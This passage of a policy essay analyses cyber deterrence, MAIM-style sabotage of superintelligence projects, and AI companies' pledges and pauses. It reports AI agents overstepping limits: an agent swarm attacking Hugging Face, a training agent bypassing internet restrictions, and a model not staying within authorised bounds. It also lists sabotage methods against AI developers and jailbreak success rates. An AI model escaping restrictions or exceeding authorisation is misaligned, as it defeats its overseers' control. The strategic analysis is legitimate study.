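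Nye has the stronger argument about the concept, since nothing in the definition of deterrence requires a government to stay passive. Fischerkeller and Harknett describe everyday cyber conflict more accurately. Volt Typhoon supports part of each view. China improved its position for years without provoking a military response, as Fischerkeller and Harknett would predict. It has not used that position to turn off the power, which fits Nye's view that states are easier to deter from the worst attacks than from lesser ones. But China may also have had no reason to do so yet, and nobody outside its government can tell whether it was deterred.

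Private ownership limits persistent engagement more than either side of this debate acknowledges. Cyber Command can enter a foreign network without asking an American company, but it has no general right to patrol an American utility's network. The FBI went to court even to clean up obsolete routers. Offensive operations may reduce the number of attacks, but owners must still deal with those that get through. Fischerkeller and Harknett later accepted part of this in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, which calls better defence necessary but not sufficient.

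### What Washington asks of companies

The current American strategy asks companies to defend themselves and, in some cases, to help attack. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) promises to "unleash the private sector" with incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks. It also promises to strengthen critical infrastructure and reduce the regulatory burden. *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the strategy introduces no mandatory security requirements for that infrastructure. The strategy therefore relies on companies to pay for protection that largely benefits others, and it does not say which incentives would persuade them to do so.

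Companies have mostly been free to ignore later requests as well. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* describes a campaign that began on 30 November 2026. The FBI warned that some attackers now go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It urged companies to decide in advance who can act in an emergency and to check software updates before installing them, which is sound advice after NotPetya.

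President Trump had gone further on offense on 12 August. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), vetted American companies may break into the networks of foreign criminal groups to spy on them or disrupt them. A company can gather leads from its commercial customers and propose an operation. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security review every proposal, and the company may not act without written approval. The officials cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law. The departments may also demand a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. As with DuPont at Hanford, the companies would do the work, but the government would decide what work to allow.

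The programme covers criminals and not states, but the two are hard to tell apart. Officials must assume that a foreign group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Even a group that takes some orders from a government can be a target, because the memorandum exempts only groups that belong to a government or work wholly under its direction. Nye mentions "Guccifer 2.0", who claimed to be a Romanian blogger but seems to have been a front for Russian intelligence in 2016. If an American company disrupted a similar front, thinking it was a criminal gang, Moscow could reasonably see this as an American attack on its intelligence service.

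It is also unclear how many companies will take part. Two months after the announcement, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government had not decided how to pay them or what legal protection they would have. Some in the industry are uneasy about the wider trend. *Going on the Offensive* (Tan, 2026), a post for the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, describes more governments building up offensive capabilities and becoming more willing to use them.

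### Companies that hold the offensive capability

Sony, Merck, Colonial and the utilities were victims who had to defend themselves against weapons that other people held. But frontier developers own systems that can be used to attack, and they choose who else may use them.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the cyber capability level it calls Critical. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In another test, on recently disclosed flaws in browser software, it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which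 OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

These results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company has a product to sell. But it also delayed parts of Astra's release and restricted what most customers could do with it, which would be costly if it were only boasting. In tests designed to get around the general version's refusals of harmful cyber requests, it turned down 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so OpenAI added filters and monitoring.

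OpenAI first gave access for advanced cyber work to a small group of "alpha testers", and planned to include more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. *Path to Astra* doesn't name the testers or describe any government role in choosing them. Early access is deterrence by denial, because the testers can find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers obtain a comparable model, but here a company decides whom to protect first. During the Cold War, Washington decided which allies its nuclear guarantee covered, and those allies could at least argue with an elected government about it.

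There is a good case for starting with a short list of users. Each additional user is another chance for the capability to leak, and if the makers of a popular browser fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But owners of old equipment benefit least. The owners of the routers that Volt Typhoon used could not have installed a fix, because the manufacturers had stopped issuing updates. A small water utility is a much less attractive customer than a software company, but it may need direct help more.

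The problem that Nye found in companies' spending on security can recur when an AI developer chooses whom to supply. OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). That revenue depends on what customers will pay, which may have little to do with how much harm the country would suffer if their systems failed.

A rival government has reason to watch the same list of testers, because a tester that can use Astra to find a flaw in its own systems can, in principle, use it against someone else's. OpenAI may see its testers as defenders, but China or Russia would see foreign organisations gaining early access to a means of attack, and would have no way to check how they used it.

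## Can states deter one another from building superintelligence when companies are building it?

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, but the major American developers say they are aiming for it or something close. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to the race to build it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that could make one state dominant, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They describe states threatening other states, but they also note that powerful corporations are financing several "AI Manhattan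 Projects".

### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 copies of an AI that did first-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of work would take a year. A state whose companies were a few months ahead might then pull far enough ahead to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles. If the developers lost control of the AI, every other state would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

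Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of ways to do so:

- spying on a developer's internal messages, its buildings and its employees' devices;
- secretly stealing model weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often, with the help of hackers or blackmailed insiders;
- openly attacking data centres or their power plants through computer networks, or deleting code;
- striking data centres or power plants physically;
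- attacking many data centres at once, or threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the lower rungs of the escalation ladder will probably be enough. Training runs fail for many reasons, so a developer may not know whether a failure was an attack or bad luck. This uncertainty helps a saboteur who wants to avoid a crisis. But if sabotage passes for bad luck, it only delays one project and does not deter the developer or anyone else from trying again.

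The paper also proposes ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. States would tell each other which acts belong on which rung of the escalation ladder. They would improve their cyberattacks so that they did not need missiles, put data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. They would also agree not to bury or fortify data centres, on the model of the 1972 limits on missile defences. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. Hendrycks and colleagues see all this as temporary and hope it will give states time to arrange a slow, jointly supervised path to superintelligence.

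Despite the name, MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AI race, includes a simple version of the nuclear case. A state would gain V by destroying its rival's arsenal. It succeeds with probability π, suffers damage D if it fails, and pays I to make the attempt. It attacks only if

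V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a state with an even chance of success needs a prize above 1,020 to justify trying, and a state with a one in ten chance needs a prize above 9,100. Missiles that can survive an attack keep the chance of success, π, low, so each side can safely wait. The model's AI race has no equivalent of these missiles, because the winner dominates every field and nobody can retaliate afterwards.

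Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore describe it as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In response to the objection that victims could not tell who had attacked them, they argue that a developer that expects sabotage from somebody already has a reason to hold back.

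### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM is already the default, because large data centres are hard to hide and developers are easy to hack. They also advise states to keep one another's projects exposed and make the standoff safer. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney examined only the forecast and complained that Hendrycks and colleagues had blurred it with the advice.

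In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later split the forecast into three steps. He put a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he thought it 60 per cent likely to delay American development by at least six months through sabotage. If China caused such a delay, he thought the United States 60 per cent likely to back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent.

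The figures are one researcher's guesses, but the last step is where ownership matters. Delaney treats the United States as one actor, though he acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the government decides to back down, and then a 0.8 chance that it gets the companies to comply. The total falls from 25 to 20 per cent. If the chance of compliance is 0.5, the total falls to 13 per cent. Delaney expects Washington to take more control once Chinese sabotage begins, and he is probably right. But deterrence is supposed to work before any sabotage begins, while the companies are still making their own decisions.

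A reader can accept the forecast but reject the advice. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States fortifies its AI projects, hides their progress and threatens saboteurs with massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM. According to Delaney, the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

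The advice also conflicts with companies' own interests. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that developers protect their models well enough to keep out well-financed terrorists, but they do not recommend the stronger protection needed against the most capable states. A developer that followed this advice would leave its most valuable property open to Chinese intelligence. Shareholders would be unlikely to welcome that risk for the sake of strategic stability, so a government that wanted such exposure would probably have to require it.

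### Can rivals see the danger in time?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that deterrence works only if there is some level of AI progress that a rival can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent superintelligence.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could reliably detect each other's progress toward superintelligence. Spies and satellites can count data centres and chips, but new algorithms and better uses of data also drive progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. A rival that watches only hardware can therefore miss a breakthrough or infer one that hasn't happened. For example, American analysts might mistake a stockpile of chips for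 a bid for superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud service. If each side expects the other to attack on such evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles that proved the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Some senior American officials still refused to believe it, as Iskander Rehman recounts in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He expects no comparable physical trace when somebody first runs a superintelligent system.

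Private ownership makes AI development harder to observe in some ways and easier in others. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, some of them spread over several sites, and each company is a separate intelligence target. But he also finds their security remarkably lax, and thinks China can spy on American developers more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones. An agent who learns how far a developer has got may also learn how to copy its work, and the victim cannot tell which the agent came for.

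Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would help. That is fair, but the proposals would take years to negotiate. Until then, under a policy of sabotaging dangerous projects, an intelligence mistake can lead to an attack.

The same doubt applies to red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. AI progress comes in small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances so gradually that no step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough line. They add that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack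 could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

That example is weaker than it looks, because everybody notices a blackout and the United States does not have to define one in advance. The automation of research has no single moment that everybody would notice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages have arguably begun, because AI systems already do so much of the programming in AI development. A company automates its research through many small decisions about which tasks to give its models, and its own government may not know about most of them.

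### How much would sabotage achieve?

Destroying a data centre does not destroy the knowledge of how to train a model. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild, move its training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a deeper problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND. A state that halts its project under threat loses roughly what it would lose if the rival carried out the threat, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. To deter it, the rival has to threaten something worse than losing the project, or offer something in return for stopping.

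Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage must spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, others learn how determined it is. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect recursive AI improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to intervene. The reply is reasonable, but it defends MAIM as a way to slow a project and learn about it rather than deter it. Sabotage can set a project back without deterring the state behind it. The Stuxnet software, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for covert sabotage, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

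Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they point out that Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Threats of sabotage can also provoke counter-threats. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Delaney adds that the United States could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile heading for a data centre carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

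Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for superintelligence as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They think escalation would be unavoidable in an unregulated race, and that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models. Starting with cyberattacks at least gives both sides a chance to stop before anyone fires a missile. They are right that removing MAIM would not remove the fear behind it, but states have often lived with that kind of fear. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and in the end did nothing.

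Mueller and Mazarr, who both helped write the RAND commentary, have each proposed another route to stability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient, so that an attack would achieve too little to be worth the risk. This is deterrence by denial, directed at potential saboteurs, and it is nearly the opposite of keeping projects exposed. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

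### Whose decision does the threat have to change?

A successful cyberattack ruins a training run no matter who owns the computers. Ownership matters when a rival state hopes to stop the run without attacking, because then someone has to decide to stop it. In the United States, either the company or the government can make that decision, and they stand to gain and lose different amounts.

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that China threatens to sabotage an American company's project, and the chance of sabotage is 0.5 if the company continues. The company would gain 40 by continuing, mostly from investors and product sales along the way, and would keep this gain even if the project were sabotaged. It would lose 60 from sabotage, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 60 = 30. This is less than the 40 it would gain, so it continues.

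The United States gains only 20 from the project and would lose 100, because power cuts, falling markets and a crisis with China would hurt many people outside the company. Its expected loss is 50, which exceeds its gain by 30, so it would prefer the company to stop. The government will restrain the company only if its losses from doing so, including lawsuits, political opposition and harm to the rest of the industry, are less than 30.

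More generally, let p be the chance of sabotage, g and l the company's gain and loss, and G and L the state's. The company stops voluntarily if pl > g. The state wants it to stop if pL > G, and makes it stop if doing so costs less than pL − G. With these numbers, the state wants the company to stop once p exceeds 0.2, but the company won't do so voluntarily until p exceeds two thirds. Between those values, the threat deters the state but not the company, because most of the damage would fall on other people, as it would for the utility that would not buy a worthwhile security upgrade.

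| Change to the example | Company's gain minus expected loss | State's gain minus expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 − 30 = 10 | 20 − 50 = −30 | The company continues unless the state can restrain it for less than 30 |
| The state can restrain the company at a cost of 5 | 10 | −30 | The state stops the project |
| The chance of sabotage falls to 0.3 | 40 − 18 = 22 | 20 − 30 = −10 | The state acts only if restraint costs less than 10 |
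| The chance of sabotage rises to 0.7 | 40 − 42 = −2 | 20 − 70 = −50 | The company stops by itself |
| The state promises to cover half the company's loss | 40 − 15 = 25 | 20 − 65 = −45 | The company has more reason to continue, and the state more reason to stop it |
| The company's gain falls to 25 and the state's rises to 60 | 25 − 30 = −5 | 60 − 50 = 10 | The company stops unless the state makes it continue |

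The last row shows that private ownership can also help deterrence. A cautious company may give in to a threat that its government would defy. Under strong state control, the outcome depends on the state's decision, so control makes the threat effective again only if the state itself wants restraint.

The example assumes that the company collects its gain before any retaliation. In George's formula, the aggressor gains only if nobody retaliates. The company's expected gain from continuing would then be 0.5 × 40 = 20, less than its expected loss of 30, so it would stop. Frontier developers are closer to the company in the example, since they sell access to one model while they train the next. A laboratory that had no products and could gain only by reaching superintelligence would be easier to deter.

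In principle, the government could pay the company to stop. Continuing is worth only 10 to the company, and stopping is worth 30 to the government, so any payment between 10 and 30 would leave both better off. But the company would exaggerate what it was giving up, and its competitors would want payments too. Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute mentions a milder bargain that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have suggested. Developers would give the government more insight into their models and faster access to them in return for intelligence about foreign adversaries, cheaper computing or federal land with a power supply. A company that had come to rely on this help would be easier to restrain.

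China can probably restrain its companies much more easily, given the control that Segal describes. Leading Chinese developers must assist the government whenever it asks, as Arnold notes in AI Frontiers. If the United States threatened to sabotage a Chinese project, Beijing could therefore order the developer to comply, whereas Washington might agree to a Chinese demand and still have to fight its own companies in court. If Beijing expects this, it has less reason to accept a standoff in which its own projects stop and American ones may not.

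Hendrycks and colleagues reject nationalisation, which could close the gap by giving Washington similar control, and favour light legislation, such as compulsory testing and clearer liability. Under such laws the government would learn more about a project, but could not necessarily halt it within days. Rehman points to stronger powers, noting that Lincoln took over telegraph lines and railways in the Civil War and that the Defense Production Act of 1950 could compel AI companies to support the military in a conflict with China. But to satisfy a rival's ultimatum, the government would have to make a company stop its project rather than work for the government, which is likely to be harder to defend in Congress and in court.

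### Threatening the company directly

A rival could also pressure the developer directly instead of its government. North Korean hackers did this to Sony, and the studio cancelled its film before the president had said anything. In the example, the company would stop if its possible loss rose from 60 to more than 80. A rival might raise it that far by threatening to publish the company's secrets, targeting its scientists or cutting off its suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing can take few sales away from them, but it has more influence over the companies that make their hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so a dispute over them could easily grow into one over the island.

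Companies are tempting targets because they are less able to fight back than states. Rehman calls the private sector's lead in military technology a possible "dangerous seam" in American deterrence, because Washington has not said which companies or computing facilities it would defend. A rival might hack a firm, thinking it a commercial matter, and discover too late that the United States regards it as an attack on the nation. He suggests that the government declare some AI laboratories off limits. This would be a form of extended deterrence, like the American commitment to defend West Berlin.

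Such a guarantee would undermine MAIM by protecting the company from the threat that was supposed to hold the project back. If China believed the guarantee, the chance of sabotage would fall. At a chance of 0.3, the company in the example has more reason to continue and the state has less reason to restrain it. The government could protect only developers that accepted limits, but that would require the power over them that it lacked to begin with.

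Direct threats have another weakness. Schelling pointed out that a threat must come with a promise, so the company has to believe that the rival will leave it alone if it stops. Two governments can at least negotiate such a promise, and if one breaks it, the other can break a commitment in return. A company has no diplomatic channels, and a private bargain with Beijing might violate its own country's laws. The company would also want to know what would happen to its competitors.

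### Several companies at once

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the usual case for racing in *Against racing to AGI* as a game between two players. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this misdescribes the choice states face, since a race also raises the risk of a catastrophe that harms everybody. The game may describe two American developers better, because a company that pauses can lose customers and investors to one that does not, and its managers feel that loss long before any catastrophe.

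Foreign sabotage of one company can even help its competitors, which may pick up its customers. The threat of sabotage then restrains the industry only if it covers every developer, and the same is true of a halt enforced by the government. Suppose the United States has three companies like the one in the example and can restrain each at a cost of 12. If there were only one company, restraining it would be worthwhile, because the government would gain 30. But with three, China still has a reason to attack if the government restrains one and the other two continue. Restraining all three would cost 36, more than the 30 the government would gain, so it restrains none of them.

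The saboteur has a similar problem. If each attack on a company independently has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping all three is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, so at least one project would survive nearly half the time. An attack on a shared supplier, such as a cloud company, could disable several projects together, but it would also disrupt hospitals, banks and shops that use the same machines. Such indiscriminate sabotage would be far more likely to start a war, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid it.

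Merging the companies into one national project would give China a single government to deter and a single project to watch. It would also look more like a bid for dominance than anything the companies do separately. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues warn against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They write that satellites could easily spot it and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

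## Can a company's promises and pauses reassure a rival state?

A state has less reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if it believes the project will stay within safe limits. In 2026 American companies gave other countries some reasons to believe this and removed others. Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, OpenAI suspended some of its training, and both companies let outside evaluators in. The companies were mostly addressing Americans, but officials in Beijing can read the same announcements. How much each step should reassure those officials depends on what the company gave up, how much outsiders could see, and how easily the company could reverse it.

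### Sunk costs and tied hands

Costly signals work because a bluffer would be unwilling to send them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divided them into two types. Leaders can sink costs by spending money they cannot recover whatever happens next, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that will lose them support at home if they break it. Fearon called this loss of support an audience cost. Slantchev argues that a single military move can do both. When Kennedy asked Congress for money and reservists in July 1961, he spent heavily on soldiers and also made it more humiliating for himself to give up Berlin.

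Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more types of signaling cost. Installment costs come later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. The sender bears reducible costs at once but can recover some of them later, depending on how it acts. In Quek's experiments, all four types made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when low.

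A company that delays a product loses the revenue it would have earned. If it publishes a pledge, its customers, employees or regulators may punish it for breaking its word, but some of them may also reward it for making the pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He presents this as a way to spread good practice, and it may well work, but a foreign government could conclude that a company that cared only about hiring would adopt the same practices. A company's losses therefore count as a signal only to the extent that they exceed these benefits.

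A pledge also does little to tie a company's hands if nobody can tell when the company breaks it. Let g be what the company gains by breaking a promise, t what it loses if others find out, and d the chance that they do. It has a reason to keep the promise only if

d × t > g

Suppose a company has promised to hold back a model, and would lose 30 in sales, staff and fines if others caught it cheating. With an even chance of detection, its expected loss is 15. If its competitors are also holding back, breaking the promise would earn it 20, so it cheats. If outside inspectors raise the chance of detection to 0.9, the expected loss is 27 and it keeps the promise. But if its competitors press ahead, breaking the promise might be worth 60, and then it would cheat even if detection were certain.

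### How a government could reassure its rivals

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country that expected to be trampled might start a war to prevent it, so the United States has a selfish reason to reassure other countries.

Patell and Guest think sunk costs are poorly suited to reassuring a rival, because spending money in advance cannot prove good intentions. Suppose that avoiding war is worth 50 to a restrained American government, while an aggressive one gains the same 50 plus perhaps 100 from dominating its rivals later. Both governments will pay for a signal that costs 40, but only the aggressive one will pay for a signal that costs 60.

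Tying hands is better in principle because a government is penalized only if it breaks its word. In this example the penalty would have to exceed 100, and Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary audience costs are large enough. American voters might forgive a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country that had achieved dominance might no longer care. Intentions can also change. One president's sincere promise does not bind the next, and the same president might think differently after gaining far more power.

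Patell and Guest therefore discuss stronger assurances. The United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. It could also try to build AI systems that were unable or unwilling to help with trampling. Such systems would be the most convincing assurance, but developers cannot yet make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would also need to know that no secret system existed.

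Partial reassurance may be enough in practice. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can give any country dominance over others, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would abuse its position. They may also expect to catch up. A government with these doubts needs only enough reassurance to make war look like the greater risk. Patell and Guest suggest combining modest measures. One is regular diplomacy, which gives rivals fresh evidence of American intentions. Another is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave.

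Companies write those documents, so Washington would need their cooperation or a law to send this signal. A company could also send a weaker signal on its own. But anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals, so Beijing would have reason to wonder whether the American military had a copy without those refusals.

Patell and Guest otherwise say little about companies. They defend their focus on the government by arguing that it can buy what companies develop, that it may become more closely involved with them, and that rivals may believe it already is. For the last point, they cite Xiao's research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Xiao found that researchers in China's military kept treating DeepMind's achievements as a sign of American national strength, even though DeepMind was based in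 London.

China's military researchers do not make policy, and they may exaggerate foreign threats to win funding. But if China's leaders think the same way, they see American companies' technical progress as American power, even though those companies cannot make promises on the American government's behalf.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards were not ready in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

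Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It explained that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This corresponds to the case in the earlier example where breaking the promise is worth 60.

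Anthropic replaced the pledge with two conditional ones, which apply to models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If all its competitors at that level can show strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The pledges are therefore weakest in a close race against a careless competitor. The policy makes no exception for foreign companies, so one reckless Chinese developer could release Anthropic from both. In principle, Beijing could strengthen the pledges by making Chinese developers show strong safeguards, but Anthropic alone would judge the evidence.

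The old pledge bound Anthropic less tightly than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on his post recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in that way.

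Anthropic did incur an audience cost. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The company evidently preferred this loss of credibility to keeping a promise that its competitors had not made.

Williams and Freund argue that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have pushed others to act. A report admitting that the risk was unacceptable would have less effect if the company carried on. They add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation. Even so, they came to view the change more positively as they studied it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. A rival state can also learn from that honesty that a developer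 known for caution expects to keep going under enough competitive pressure.

Anthropic can also rewrite the new policy at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee its mission. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, 37 days after version 3.0.

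### The call to pace the frontier

By September, Amodei (2026) wanted the whole industry to slow down, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps.

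Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A rival state would care whether companies slow their research or only withhold the results. If an American company keeps a model to itself, foreign criminals cannot misuse it, but the company can still use it to build a better one or offer it to the American government.

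An essay costs little to publish. This one might have hurt Anthropic with investors, since the company had confidentially filed initial paperwork to go public. But it may also have pleased regulators and cautious customers, and a limit on every developer's speed does little harm to a company already near the front. Outsiders cannot tell whether the essay hurt Anthropic overall.

The content of a company's promise matters more to a rival state than what the company gives up to make it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to fear both that an American project will go wrong and that it will succeed. Pacing addresses the first fear. But Amodei says that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he backs restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*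 reports. If pacing works as he hopes, the United States will keep its lead and have models it can rely on. That would do little to reassure Chinese leaders who worry about American dominance.

Amodei's warnings may even add to a rival state's worry. In June he called AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence". An American executive who says this to win support for regulation also gives foreign military planners a reason to ask for more money.

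Amodei's November sequel proposed a federal law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". It also called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Beijing has reason to want the same answer, because a yes would give it something to negotiate about, while a no would mean he is proposing a slower and safer race that he still wants America to win.

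### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI gave up computing time as well as making statements. According to *Path to Astra*, it announced in August that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised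 to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These are sunk costs, since OpenAI will not get back the lost weeks or the sales it would have made in them. Outsiders cannot easily work out the total, because a company can put idle computers to other uses. The total was probably large enough to deter a company that only wanted good publicity.

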